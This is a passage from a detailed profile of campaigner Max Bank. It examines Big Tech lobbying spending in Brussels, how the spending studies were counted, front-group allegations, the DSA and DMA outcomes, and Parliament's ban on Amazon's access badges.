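# Max Bank: campaigner on technology companies' lobbying and EU digital policy

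## Who is Max Bank, and how did he come to work on technology companies?

Max Bank is a German economist and campaigner who works on lobbying in the European Union and on the market power of large technology companies. He is EU Competition Lead at Rebalance Now, a small Cologne organisation that opposes monopoly power. He helped found it in 2023 and moved there in autumn 2025 after about a decade at LobbyControl, another Cologne group, which monitors lobbying in Germany and the EU. Many online profiles still list LobbyControl as his employer. In his field, "Big Tech" usually means Amazon, Apple, Google (Alphabet), Meta and Microsoft.

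Before working on technology companies, Bank wrote a doctoral thesis on West German economic policy in the 1950s, campaigned on banks after the financial crisis and spent several years on trade agreements.

### The thesis and Attac

The University of Cologne awarded Bank his doctorate on 4 December 2013. In *Stunde der Neoliberalen?* ("Hour of the neoliberals?"), Bank (2013) asked how far a network of neoliberal politicians, academics, journalists and businessmen shaped economic policy under Konrad Adenauer, chancellor from 1949 to 1963. "Neoliberal" has an older German sense here. Economists such as Wilhelm Röpke wanted a market economy in which the state protects competition, so they favoured strict laws against cartels (agreements between firms to fix prices or share out markets).

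Bank traced the network through the German-speaking members of the Mont Pèlerin Society, an international association of liberal intellectuals that dates from 1947. He then followed those members through disputes over the central bank law, the competition law of 1957 and the revaluation of the D-Mark in 1961.

The competition law is the case closest to his later work. An early draft, which had American support, proposed a comprehensive ban on cartels. After the Allies withdrew from the matter in 1952, business associations, especially industrial ones, regained their influence, and the law parliament finally passed contained numerous exemptions. Bank considered this a defeat for many in the network, though he acknowledged that a ban in principle was something of an achievement given Germany's history of cartels.

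The campaign for revaluation went better. Its supporters published articles, wrote to the president of the central bank, and brought journalists from *Le Monde* and the *New York Times* to a normally discreet meeting of the society in Kassel. But Bank thought that support from abroad was decisive.

In the abstract in the EconBiz library catalogue, Bank judged that the network was very well organised and had considerable influence on parts of economic policy, but rather little on the economic order as a whole. He mapped people and organisations and then followed them through a particular law, a method that resembles the one in his later reports on technology companies. The finding also cautions readers of those reports that organisation and access do not by themselves amount to influence, since this network had a sympathetic economics minister in Ludwig Erhard and still lost much of what it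 wanted.

Before he finished his thesis, Bank also volunteered in the coordination group of Attac Germany, part of an international network critical of economic globalisation. According to an undated speaker biography, *Max Bank*, he concentrated there on banks and financial markets. He and Steffen Stierle signed the lead article in Attac's *Rundbrief 2011 3* (2011), a members' newsletter from the middle of the euro crisis. They argued that governments were using the crisis to push its costs onto ordinary people through spending cuts and privatisation, and that new EU powers over national budgets would take decisions away from elected parliaments. They wanted financial regulation strong enough to break the power of the financial sector. The article's headline called the policy "neoliberal", which by then meant austerity and deregulation, although the neoliberals in his thesis had wanted to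 break up cartels.

The same year, *Krötenwanderung jetzt!* (Bank, Berta and colleagues, 2011) urged customers to change banks and press for a different banking system. *Krötenwanderung* means "toad migration", and *Kröten* is also slang for money. The editors thanked LobbyControl for its research, along with its staff member Uli Müller, who later founded Rebalance Now with Bank. Another editor, Jutta Sundermann, now sits on LobbyControl's board.

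### From trade agreements to technology companies

By January 2016 Bank was at LobbyControl. His author profile at the Green European Journal describes him as a researcher and campaigner on EU lobbying with a special focus on trade policy. His article for the journal that month, "TTIP's Dangerous Regulatory Duet", was about the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP), which the EU and the United States were then negotiating.

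The "duet" was regulatory cooperation, under which officials on both sides would have told each other early about planned rules, heard comments from interested parties and looked for ways to reduce the differences. Supporters expected cheaper trade, because manufacturers would no longer have to satisfy two sets of tests for the same product. Critics, including LobbyControl, objected that large companies would get a chance to weaken a rule before any parliament had seen it. Neither claim was tested in practice, because the negotiations stopped after the American election of November 2016.

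Two years later Bank wrote in LobbyControl's newsletter, *rundbrief* (2018), about investor arbitration, which lets a foreign investor sue a state before private arbitrators instead of the ordinary courts. In March 2018 the European Court of Justice had ruled that the arbitration clause in a treaty between the Netherlands and Slovakia was incompatible with EU law. Bank suggested that this could be the beginning of the end for what he called a parallel justice system for corporations. He counted 196 treaties between EU members that the ruling affected, including 14 with Germany, and reported that well-known lawyers expected consequences for CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

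He was right about the first part. In 2020 most member states agreed to end the investment treaties among themselves. His expectation about CETA proved wrong when the same court found in 2019 that the agreement's reformed investment tribunals were compatible with EU law.

In the same issue, Bank criticised Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, for belonging to the Group of Thirty, which Bank described as a lobby group of the financial industry. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had already called on Draghi to leave the group. Bank agreed and wanted a clear separation between the central bank and the industry.

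The objection to regulatory cooperation was that companies would reach officials before the public did, and the objection to Draghi's membership was that a public official was too close to the firms his institution dealt with. Both objections apply with little change to a technology company that lobbies on a draft law in Brussels. By 2021, when Bank co-wrote a report on such lobbying, the subject had become his specialty, and the speaker biography lists the growing power of Big Tech as his primary focus.

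In his profile on the social network Bluesky, Bank (2025) still listed trade policy alongside Big Tech. When Donald Trump attacked the EU's digital laws in August 2025, Bank called on the EU to respond with its anti-coercion instrument, a 2023 law that allows trade restrictions against countries that apply economic pressure. In October he wrote that American technology companies were trying to weaken the enforcement of European rules with their government's backing. In 2016 the fear had been that a treaty would give American interests a say over European regulation, and nine years later Bank saw the same danger in open political pressure.

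Bank's work on technology companies added a link between lobbying and competition. A dominant firm has more money to spend on politics and more to lose from a new rule, so, as Bank put it in October 2025, "market power and lobby power go hand in hand". On this view, a lobby register can address only part of the problem, and competition law has to deal with the rest. His campaign to break up Google's advertising business follows from this view.

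### How the EU makes its digital laws

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the 27 national governments sit, each amend the proposal, and both must approve the same text before it becomes law. Negotiators from the three institutions usually settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. A company that dislikes a clause can therefore lobby Commission officials while they draft it, members of Parliament while they amend it, and national ministries throughout.

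Three such laws recur in Bank's work:

- The Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 sets duties and bans for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper may not, for example, rank its own services above those of its rivals.
- The Digital Services Act (DSA), also of 2022, covers the responsibilities of online platforms for content, advertising and risks to users.
- The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since August 2024 and applies in stages, with separate rules for general-purpose AI models, meaning models that people can use for many tasks, such as those behind chatbots.

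The Commission itself enforces the DMA, the DSA for the very largest platforms, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so companies have reason to keep lobbying it long after a law has passed.

Much of what outsiders know about this lobbying comes from the EU Transparency Register, a public database where organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their budgets, staff and interests. In the 2018 newsletter, Bank's colleague Timo Lange called the register voluntary and full of gaps, and complained that the Council had no register. A 2021 agreement brought the Council into the register and made registration a condition for certain contacts, such as meetings with commissioners.

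The organisations still supply their own figures, which can be wrong. In October 2025 Bank shared the news that Allied for Startups had to correct its declared budget after LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained. Both complainants regard the association as a front group for Big Tech, one that appears to speak for small firms while large companies fund it.

### LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory

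LobbyControl was founded in 2005 and is funded mainly by its supporters. Its *About Us* lists an income of 2.056 million euros for 2024, including 923,000 euros from members' fees, 739,000 from individual donations, 230,000 from foundations and non-profit organisations, and 50,000 from publications and guided tours. These main sources account for all but about 114,000 euros. The group took no money from companies or public institutions.

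LobbyControl is also a lobby group itself, and is listed in the Lobbyregister, the German parliament's register of organisations that lobby it or the federal government. In its March 2026 entry (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), LobbyControl reported 8,030 members at the end of 2024 and lobbying costs of between 460,001 and 470,000 euros for that year, about 100,000 euros more than in 2023. Most of its declared aims concern party finance, conflicts of interest and the lobby register. One, in Bank's old field, is for the German government to enforce the DSA and the DMA effectively, apply competition law consistently and tighten it in places.

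Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl's partner in the technology work, is a Brussels-based research and campaign group that started in 1997. It concentrates on corporate lobbying of the EU institutions and gets its money mainly from charitable foundations. The two groups' work overlaps a good deal and differs mainly in place and audience. LobbyControl publishes almost entirely in German and covers lobbying in Berlin as well as Brussels, while Corporate Europe Observatory writes mainly in English for readers across Europe. On technology companies, they share research, publish joint analyses of the EU register and file complaints together, as they did over Allied for Startups.

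### The move to Rebalance Now

Bank co-founded Rebalance Now well before he joined its staff. *Rebalance Now*, an announcement by the Balanced Economy Project, names the four co-founders as Bank, Ulrich Müller, Nelly Grotefendt and Tina Haupt. The Balanced Economy Project is an anti-monopoly group that gave the founders some light support. Rebalance Now planned to study economic concentration in different sectors, take part in competition proceedings and build a wider movement. It first entered the Lobbyregister on 23 December 2023.

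Bank stayed at LobbyControl for almost two years. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), from 30 May, lists "Dr. Max Bank" among the seven people who lobbied for the group. On 1 October 2025 he shared a post that still described him as a LobbyControl campaigner. On 28 October he called Aline Blankertz of Rebalance Now "my colleague", and by late November his profile placed him at Rebalance Now and "previously at" LobbyControl. LobbyControl's register entry of March 2026 no longer includes him. He most likely moved in October 2025, but the exact date is unknown and, as a co-founder, he might well have called Blankertz a colleague before he changed jobs.

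Rebalance Now's entry in the Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), dated 30 June, names only Blankertz and Müller as lobbyists. That does not settle the matter, because the register covers contacts with the German parliament and government, and someone who works mainly on Brussels need not appear in it. Bank's posts are consistent with a focus on Brussels. In November 2025 he was at the European Parliament to discuss the review of the EU's merger guidelines, which he saw as a chance to strengthen merger control.

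His new employer, Rebalance Now, is much smaller than LobbyControl and is funded differently. It had 15 members in June 2025 and declared donations of between 220,001 and 230,000 euros for that year. More than four fifths came from two foundations. Stiftung Mercator gave between 70,001 and 80,000 euros for a project on a new competition policy for AI and technology, and the Schöpflin Stiftung gave between 120,001 and 130,000 euros towards general costs. Schöpflin Stiftung's undated page *Rebalance Now* puts its support at only 45,000 euros a year, but that figure is probably an early one, since the page describes the organisation as still being set up. Rebalance Now depends more on individual funders than LobbyControl, which could lose any one of its own funders and carry on much as before.

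## What did the reports find about technology companies' spending and access?

In August 2021 the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act were still drafts, and LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory wanted to know who was trying to shape them. Max Bank, Felix Duffy, Verena Leyendecker and Margarida Silva (2021) set out in *The Lobby Network* to map the companies and associations that lobbied the EU on digital policy, and their budgets, aims and access to the Commission. They found 612 companies and associations and put their combined lobbying budgets at more than €97 million a year, which by their reckoning made technology the highest-spending industry in Brussels.

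### How the authors chose the companies

The data came from the EU Transparency Register. In April 2021 the authors searched it for companies that had listed the digital economy among their interests and found 1,277. Since banks and carmakers may also follow digital policy, the authors narrowed the list to firms that sell hardware, software, telecommunications or information services. They dropped most consultancies, banks, investment firms and holding companies, and all publishers, broadcasters and postal companies.

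Because searching the register can miss firms, the authors then compared their list with the Forbes ranking of the top 100 digital companies and with the membership lists of trade associations. They included members of the main European associations, such as DigitalEurope, whether or not those members had a register entry.

The €97 million total covers fewer than 612 budgets. Eighty-four of the companies had no register entry, and another 18 had an entry without spending data. The total also excludes 69 firms, such as Bayer and Bosch, that work mainly in other sectors. Depending on how many of these 69 also lacked spending data, it includes between 441 and 510 declarations.

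The ten largest spenders accounted for about a third of the total, while three quarters of the companies had budgets of less than €200,000. Google declared €5.75 million, Facebook (now Meta) €5.5 million, Microsoft €5.25 million, Apple €3.5 million, Huawei €3 million and Amazon €2.75 million. IBM, Intel, Qualcomm and Vodafone each declared €1.75 million. The five Big Tech companies together declared almost €23 million, up from €7.3 million in 2013.

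### How a range becomes a total

Registrants declare a range, such as €100,000 to €199,999, rather than an exact sum, so calculating a total requires choosing a value within each range. Bank and his co-authors used the lowest value, except in the bottom range, below €10,000, where they used the midpoint of €5,000 because the lowest value would have been zero.

The four entries in this example are invented:

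| Invented registrant | Declared range | Lowest value | Value under the study's rule | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | €1,000,000–1,249,999 | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 | €1,249,999 |
| Firm B | €200,000–299,999 | €200,000 | €200,000 | €299,999 |
| Firm C | €100,000–199,999 | €100,000 | €100,000 | €199,999 |
| Firm D | €0–9,999 | €0 | €5,000 | €9,999 |
| **Total** | | **€1,300,000** | **€1,305,000** | **€1,759,996** |

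The highest possible total is 35 per cent higher than the total under the study's rule. The rule is therefore cautious, and "at least €97 million" is a fair description if the declarations are accurate.

It also makes the figures change in jumps over time. If Firm C's spending rose from €199,000 to €201,000, the amount counted for it would double from €100,000 to €200,000, while a rise from €101,000 to €199,000 would not change the total. These jumps should largely cancel out across several hundred firms, but they can distort the figures for a single small company.

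LobbyControl's *Lobbying power of Amazon, Google and Co. continues to grow* (2023) also describes using the lower limit of each range and €5,000 for the bottom range, and a German news report on the 2025 study, *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*, describes the same method. The totals for 2021, 2023 and 2025 are therefore comparable in this respect, though the list of companies changed each time.

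### Meetings with the Commission

The authors also counted meetings that senior Commission officials had held since late 2019 on the two draft laws and closely related subjects, such as platform regulation. They found 271, which the press release rounded to 270. Companies and their associations attended 202 of these meetings, about three quarters. Non-governmental organisations, consumer groups and trade unions attended 52, or 19 per cent. The count covers only commissioners, their personal staff and the heads of departments, because the Commission did not publish the meetings of more junior officials.

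But "industry" is a much wider group than Big Tech. Google had nine of these meetings, Facebook seven and Microsoft six. Apple and Amazon were not among the 15 most frequent visitors, the last of whom had four meetings each. The five companies had at most 30 of the 271 meetings in their own names, about 11 per cent, although associations and consultancies also represented them in others. The 202 industry meetings also include those with newspaper publishers and with Spotify, which had complained to the Commission about Apple in 2019 and had good reason to want strict rules for gatekeepers. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, had as many meetings as Facebook.

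Two officials, Filomena Chirico and Werner Stengg, took part in 158 of the meetings. Both told the authors that they made an extra effort to hear civil society's views, for instance by double-checking the positions of consumer organisations. They may well have done so, which a count of meetings cannot measure. But the imbalance also appeared in the Commission's 2020 public consultation on a new competition tool, where companies and business associations sent 65 per cent of the replies and NGOs, consumer groups and unions sent about 12 per cent.

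In Corporate Europe Observatory's press release, *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high*, Bank warned that the industry's "concentrated lobbying power threatens to water these proposals down". He asked for stricter lobbying and ethics rules, more openness from national governments, and officials who would themselves seek out civil society, academics and small businesses. He added that Big Tech's power also came from its market position and business model, which the EU would have to regulate.

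In *How Big Tech money skews the European playing-field* (Social Europe, 2021), Bank and Silva went further and wrote that policymakers "are hearing almost only the arguments of Big Tech". Their own count does not support that. Industry had far more meetings than civil society, but one meeting in five was with NGOs, consumer groups or unions, and many of the companies were not Big Tech.

The study got wide coverage. The Times published a story headlined *Big Tech dominates lobbying in Brussels*, and DW's *Big Tech tops EU lobbying spending* (2021) included replies from the companies and the Commission. Google and Huawei pointed out that they submit their data to the register, and Google added that it requires the organisations it sponsors to disclose the funding. Microsoft called itself a constructive and transparent partner to European policymakers. A Commission spokesperson said that it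 was open to meeting anyone and did not control who asked for meetings. None of them disputed the figures. The Commission spokesperson identified a real difficulty, since part of the imbalance reflects which organisations have the staff to request meetings.

### From €97 million to €151 million

The two organisations repeated the count in 2023 and 2025. Leyendecker and Bram Vranken, of Corporate Europe Observatory, presented the first update in the observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023). Duffy and Vranken spoke for the study of 29 October 2025. Bank's last documented involvement in the series was in the 2021 report.

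| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared spending per year | €97 million | €113 million | €151 million |
| Ten largest spenders | €32.75 million | €40 million | €49 million |
| Companies and associations in the register | 528 | 565 | 733 |
| Lobbyists | 1,452 people | 699 full-time equivalents | 890 full-time equivalents |

The number of lobbyists only appears to fall after 2021. The 2021 figure almost certainly counts people, many of whom lobby part-time, while the two later figures convert lobbyists' hours into full-time posts. The company counts are lower than the headline figures of 612 for 2021 and 651 for 2023 because the 2021 headline figure included 84 firms without a register entry, and the 2023 one probably included a similar number.

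Spending rose by 56 per cent in four years. Consumer prices in the euro area rose by about a fifth over the same period, so real spending grew by roughly 30 per cent.

Much of the increase after 2023 came from new entrants. The number of registered companies and associations grew by 30 per cent in two years, nearly as fast as spending, so the average budget hardly changed. Marinescu (2025), in *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha among the newcomers. Since December 2024 companies have also had to register before they can meet mid-level Commission officials. The campaigners suggested that this rule may have brought in firms that were already lobbying, according to a Computerworld España article reposted by Mincom, Cuba's communications ministry. If so, part of the recorded growth since 2023 comes from the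 disclosure of existing lobbying.

Marinescu also reports that spending was becoming more concentrated among the largest companies. They did spend more, but the ten largest spenders' share of the total fell from 34 per cent in 2021 to 32 per cent in 2025, after reaching 35 per cent in 2023.

Meta declared the highest lobbying spending in 2025, at €10 million. This is the register's top range and has no upper limit, so the true figure may be higher. Microsoft, Apple and Amazon each declared €7 million. Amazon's spending had risen by more than €4 million in two years, according to Kroet (2025) in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. Google, which ranked first in 2021, had fallen to €4.5 million, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, the five companies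 together still spent more than €35 million in 2025, over €12 million more than in the first study.

The 2025 study also counted meetings, but only those of the five Big Tech companies, on any subject, between January and June 2025. They had 146 meetings with senior Commission officials, more than one per working day, and 232 with members of the European Parliament. Amazon met the Commission most often, with 43 meetings, and Meta led in Parliament with 63. Artificial intelligence came up in 58 of the Commission meetings, data centres and cloud services in 23, and the DMA in 16. Unlike the 2021 figure of 271 meetings, these counts leave out other groups, so they cannot show whether anyone else had less access.

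In 2023, LobbyControl itself partly linked the growth in lobbying budgets to the amount of digital legislation. In The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, director-general of DigitalEurope, said that her association had grown because manufacturing, health care, defence and other European industries were becoming digital. She also described a "huge concern" among European chief executives about complex and fragmented rules. Her first point has some support, since DigitalEurope's members already included Bayer and Airbus in 2021, though they also included all five Big Tech companies. Amazon replied that it engages on issues that matter to its customers and sellers, which means working with trade associations and think tanks and talking to officials.

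### Why the €73 million of 2026 is a different count

In June 2026 the two organisations published a figure of €73 million for the technology industry's lobbying spending. This was less than half the October 2025 figure of €151 million, which could give the impression that the industry had halved its lobbying in eight months.

The two figures cover different groups. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) covers all industries but ranks only companies and associations that declare at least €1 million a year, so it leaves out the hundreds of smaller technology firms in the 2025 study. The 173 companies and associations it ranks declare €381.75 million in total, and 23 of them belong to the technology sector. The closest earlier figure is the €67 million that Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025) gives for technology registrants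 above the same threshold in February 2025. On that comparison, spending rose by about 9 per cent.

The league table also shows growth of 57.8 per cent since 2020, but the method is biased towards showing growth. The campaigners selected registrants by their size in 2026 and then looked up what the same ones had declared in 2020, so a company that had since cut its budget to below €1 million would be left out. Growth figures also depend on the starting year. Pisonero Hernández (2026), in *Tech giants top lobbying spending, shelling out €73 million*, reports a rise of 414 per cent for Amazon since 2020, to €9 million. The rise is 227 per cent if measured from the €2.75 million in the 2021 study.

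The wider sample corrects the earlier studies' impression that technology far outspends other industries. In 2021 the ten largest technology companies spent almost three times as much as the ten largest financial companies, and the press release claimed that the technology industry's budget "dwarfs" all other private-sector lobbying. In the 2026 table, technology leads finance by only €73 million to €66.75 million. Banks also do much of their lobbying through associations, the largest of which declares €6 million, and a ranking of individual companies leaves out that spending.

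### How far the declarations can be trusted

The register's staff check few of the declarations behind these totals, but the campaigners have got some errors corrected. After they complained in 2025 about suspicious entries from all sectors, registrants or the register's staff changed declarations worth €47.7 million. Reductions made up €23.1 million of that, entries that disappeared €22.2 million, and additions only €2.45 million.

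LobbyControl still says its 2026 total is probably too low, because a company that wrongly declares less than €1 million is left out of the table. Its example is Danone, which has a Brussels office and at least 2.5 full-time lobbyists but declares less than €100,000. The suspicion is reasonable, but most corrections so far have been downward, and for the 2026 table the campaigners removed 16 of 189 entries as implausibly high.

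The budgets also cover everything a company does to influence the EU, whether on artificial intelligence, tax or trade. Newspapers often missed this. The Times described the €97 million as spending on digital legislation, and Bank and Silva came close to saying the same in their article. No one can work out from the register how much a company spent on the DMA or the AI Act, or whether the money changed either law.

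Most of the budgets in the 2023 update were for 2022, and some were older. *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) presents €381.7 million as what businesses will spend this year, but the figure is the sum of their latest declarations for past years.

The total may count some money twice, for example if a company includes its DigitalEurope membership fee in its own budget and DigitalEurope also declares the lobbying that the fee pays for. This could not have affected the 2021 total much, because the ten largest associations together declared only about €3.5 million, less than 4 per cent of it. Consultancies would have caused more double counting, since Google alone paid them €1.28 million, but the total excluded most of them. The total also misses some spending, because companies often leave out what they spend on lobbying national governments about EU laws.

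The register cannot show how industry's lobbying spending compares with that of its critics. Since September 2021, organisations that consider themselves non-commercial have not declared a lobbying budget. They give their overall budget and main funders instead. An NGO that also runs courses or publishes research may have an overall budget many times larger than its spending on lobbying.

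## How does Bank say companies influence EU law, and does the evidence bear it out?

The EU register records what companies spend on lobbying, but not how that spending influences law. Bank says much of the influence works through other organisations. Lawmakers can see what a large technology company stands to gain, so its own arguments have limited effect. The company therefore also funds trade associations, think tanks, consultancies and groups of small firms, which make the same case under their own names. A member of Parliament who hears the same argument from all of them may mistake it for a broad consensus.

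Bank gave this account to SOMO, the Dutch Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, for a series on technology lobbying. *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook* (Silva and Norigami, 2026) introduced the series that February. SOMO described him as actively involved in the DMA and DSA processes. Silva had co-written the 2021 study with Bank, so the interview is not an independent check on his views. SOMO also attributes only a few passages in the interview to him, mostly about front groups. The wider argument, including the claim that lobbying changed the two laws, is SOMO's.

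LobbyControl's *Is Big Tech lobbying you?*, a briefing for members of Parliament, covers many of the same topics. It is undated, but the groups wrote it for the start of a new parliamentary term, most likely in 2024. It names no authors, but lists Bank as the person legally responsible for the content and Bram Vranken as the contact at Corporate Europe Observatory. It warns new members that Big Tech money may influence think tanks' events and reports, and that the companies also lobby national governments.

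### One message from many organisations

SOMO says the companies' message is that innovation brings growth and regulation brings stagnation. In a leaked memo, Google planned to "reset the political narrative" on the coming laws with help from academics, think tanks and allies across the Atlantic. Before the Commission published its proposals, the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, estimated in a Google-funded report that they would eliminate 2 million jobs and reduce GDP by €85 billion. A former chief competition economist of the Commission soon disputed the figures.

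Economic consultancies also wrote reports for the industry. Oxera wrote two for Amazon and one for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. All three concluded that the DMA would hold back innovation or growth. Compass Lexecon, working for Google, reached a similar conclusion. Copenhagen Economics, also working for Google, estimated that DSA rules against personalised advertising could cost the EU between €76 billion and €106 billion a year.

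The same organisations then met at events. In May 2021 the European Policy Centre, a think tank, held a discussion with Apple on how the DMA would affect small firms. Apple had no speaker on the programme, but two associations it funds were on the panel, along with Copenhagen Economics and a member of Parliament.

Oxera told SOMO that its work was "evidence-based analysis that informs policy debates" and reflected its own assessment. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is an American think tank supported by Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It called the suggestion that it would have reached other conclusions without their money "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense", and said it had also criticised large technology companies.

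ITIF may well be right about its own analysts, but SOMO's argument doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind for money. A company can fund people who already agree with it, and lawmakers will then hear more from that side than they otherwise would, even if everyone funded is sincere. This reasonably explains why companies spend the money, but it doesn't show that the analysis is wrong. ITIF's complaint that SOMO avoided the substance has some merit where SOMO names a report's funder without addressing the report's numbers.

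One of the examples also comes too late to have shaped the law. ITIF published its criticism that the DMA put "precaution over innovation" in August 2022, a month after Parliament had approved the text.

### The front groups and their replies

Bank's own contribution is mainly about astroturfing. The briefing lists four associations under that heading: SME Connect, Allied for Startups, ACT | The App Association and the European Cloud Alliance. All four get money from large technology companies, but so do many ordinary trade associations. The dispute is about whether they represent small firms.

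The best evidence concerns a group that is not on that list, the Connected Commerce Council (3C). It became active in Brussels during the DMA negotiations and, just before important votes, sent members of Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small businesses. When journalists contacted these businesses, most did not remember signing. A lobbying firm turned out to be running 3C, and Google funded its EU work. SOMO reports this itself and does not attribute it to Bank.

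3C replied that it disclosed its partnership with Google on its website and would proudly continue to advocate for small businesses. Disclosing the partnership addresses the charge of secrecy, but not the question of the signatures. 3C's reply also linked to a CCIA-funded study on the DMA's cost to European businesses.

Bank's own example is Allied for Startups. He told SOMO that it presents itself as an advocate for startups but is "pushing the agenda of Big Tech and is getting money from Big Tech". Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft are among its funders. The association denied that sponsors influence its positions and pointed to a "deep interdependence" between American funding and the growth of technology firms everywhere.

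This reply has some merit. Many startups sell through Apple's or Google's app store, find customers through targeted advertising and hope that a larger company will buy them, so they might oppose strict rules without prompting. The fact that a group takes money from sponsors and agrees with them is therefore not enough to show that it is a front. A better test is which side the association takes on questions where startups and sponsors want opposite things, such as the commission an app store charges.

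LobbyControl did something close to this for ACT, which gets more than half of its funding from Apple. It found that ACT's positions on the DMA closely matched Apple's, Corporate Europe Observatory (2023) reported when the two groups filed a complaint about ACT's register entry. ACT had also intervened on Apple's side in several antitrust cases, against what the campaigners regard as the interests of app developers. Four former employees told Bloomberg that Apple played a dominant part behind the scenes. ACT rejected this as "false and misleading" and blamed one former employee, who it alleged had been paid to make accusations.

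None of the Big Tech companies answered SOMO, according to Silva and Norigami.

### Did lobbying change the DSA and the DMA?

SOMO is confident that companies' lobbying influenced EU law. It says policymakers dropped the demand for a full ban on surveillance advertising, which targets people using their tracked online activity, because they were afraid of looking hostile to small firms and innovation. SOMO also lists two concessions in the DMA: exceptions to the duty to open up app stores, which Apple wanted, and the removal of structural separation as a possible remedy, which Google wanted.

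Whether these were losses depends on the starting point. Compared with what campaigners and some members of Parliament had asked for, the laws were weaker. Compared with the Commission's proposals of December 2020, the picture is different:

| Issue | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking-based advertising | Platforms must be open about advertising; no ban | No such advertising to minors, or to anyone on the basis of sensitive data such as health or religion |
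| Other app stores on a gatekeeper's devices | Gatekeeper must allow them, but may protect the device and its operating system | Same duty and exception, with a further exception for users' security |
| Structural remedies | Possible after three breach decisions in five years, if behavioural remedies would not do | Possible after three breach decisions in eight years |

Parliament and the Council made the advertising rules stricter than the Commission had proposed, but widened an existing exception in the app store rules. SOMO's last example is wrong as stated, because the final DMA still allows structural remedies against a gatekeeper that repeatedly breaks the rules. The companies may have influenced the Commission's proposals, since they were lobbying before December 2020.

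To show that lobbying caused a change, a researcher would need a draft without the change, a lobby paper requesting it and a later draft containing it. Other explanations would also have to be unlikely. A government might have wanted the same thing for its own reasons, or lawyers might have advised that a clause would not survive in court. Notes or testimony from the negotiators would help most. Counting the requests that failed would also be useful, but campaigners rarely count them.

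For the DSA and the DMA, SOMO has the lobby papers and the final laws but little evidence of what happened in between. In *By invitation only*, Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to study a different law, the first "omnibus" package, which cut companies' sustainability duties. They compared the main lawmakers' meeting records with companies' lobbying positions. They describe the result as evidence of "policy capture risks", which is about the strongest conclusion such material can support, although elsewhere they write that narrow consultation made the deregulation possible.

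In LobbyControl's *EU-Lobbyreport 2024*, Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt (2024) name the DMA first among the cases where the EU had curbed corporate interests. They acknowledge that civil society is sometimes heard in Brussels, but complain that its smaller staff and budgets put it at a structural disadvantage. The record of the two laws fits this view better than the idea that companies simply buy the result, because both laws passed even though the companies strongly opposed them and spent far more than their critics.

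### Amazon's access to Parliament

Bank also took part in a campaign against Amazon. The company had declined to attend hearings in May 2021 and January 2024 at which Parliament's employment committee examined working conditions in its warehouses, and a visit to warehouses in Germany and Poland planned for December 2023 did not take place. On 5 February 2024 members of the committee asked Parliament's president to withdraw the badges that let Amazon's lobbyists enter the building without an invitation.

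More than 30 trade unions and other organisations, including LobbyControl, then backed the request. Bank explained why in Social Europe's *Amazon* (2024), an article he signed with Vranken, Silva and the trade unionist Oliver Roethig. They pointed out that Amazon had nine meetings with members of Parliament in January 2024 alone, one the day after the hearing it missed. In a Corporate Europe Observatory press release that month, Bank himself said that "it is disrespectful not to attend a parliamentary hearing".

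On 27 February Parliament withdrew all 14 of Amazon's long-term access badges and stopped issuing new ones. Dragoș Pîslaru, who chaired the committee, said in the European Parliament's *14 long-term access badges for representatives of Amazon revoked* that Amazon had repeatedly been unavailable on the dates offered, but now seemed ready to cooperate.

In a letter of 14 March, published by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), the campaigners asked Parliament to extend the ban to consultancies that lobby for Amazon and to keep out Amazon staff who came as guests. They also asked members to refuse to meet the company elsewhere. Bank called a "strict and comprehensive lobby ban" the right signal to deter monopoly power from undermining democratic institutions. The line also appeared in The Brussels Times' *Amazon faces call for 'comprehensive' lobbying ban in European Parliament*.

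Parliament imposed a narrower ban, which left Amazon with plenty of access. Euronews (2025) counted 66 meetings between members and Amazon in the year to June 2025, most of them about digital infrastructure, competitiveness and digital laws such as the AI Act. Members listed 19 of the meetings as taking place in Parliament, though some of these may have been online or with consultants.

The badges did give the committee something to bargain with. According to The Brussels Times' *Amazon's European Parliament lobbying ban extended*, Parliament kept the ban in place after Amazon failed to send its most senior executives to another hearing in June 2025. Amazon attended the next one, on 28 January 2026. Agence Europe's *Amazon lobbyists should, in principle, regain their permanent European Parliament access badges* (2026) reported that Parliament's administration then began to restore the badges,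 on condition that the warehouse visit took place and with a review after six months.

Amazon has had its access back since May 2026. The visit took place only at the end of October, when seven members of the committee went to two warehouses in Germany and one in Poland, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon warehouse visit highlights need for EU workplace AI rules, says MEP*. They found that management and workers' representatives described working conditions starkly differently. Amazon said it was proud of its working conditions and welcomed "any good-faith scrutiny".

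Amazon has now met the two conditions that the March 2024 letter set out for lifting the ban, a hearing and a visit. It is harder to tell how much the campaigners contributed, because the committee had asked for the ban before the campaigners published their first letter.

### The register complaints

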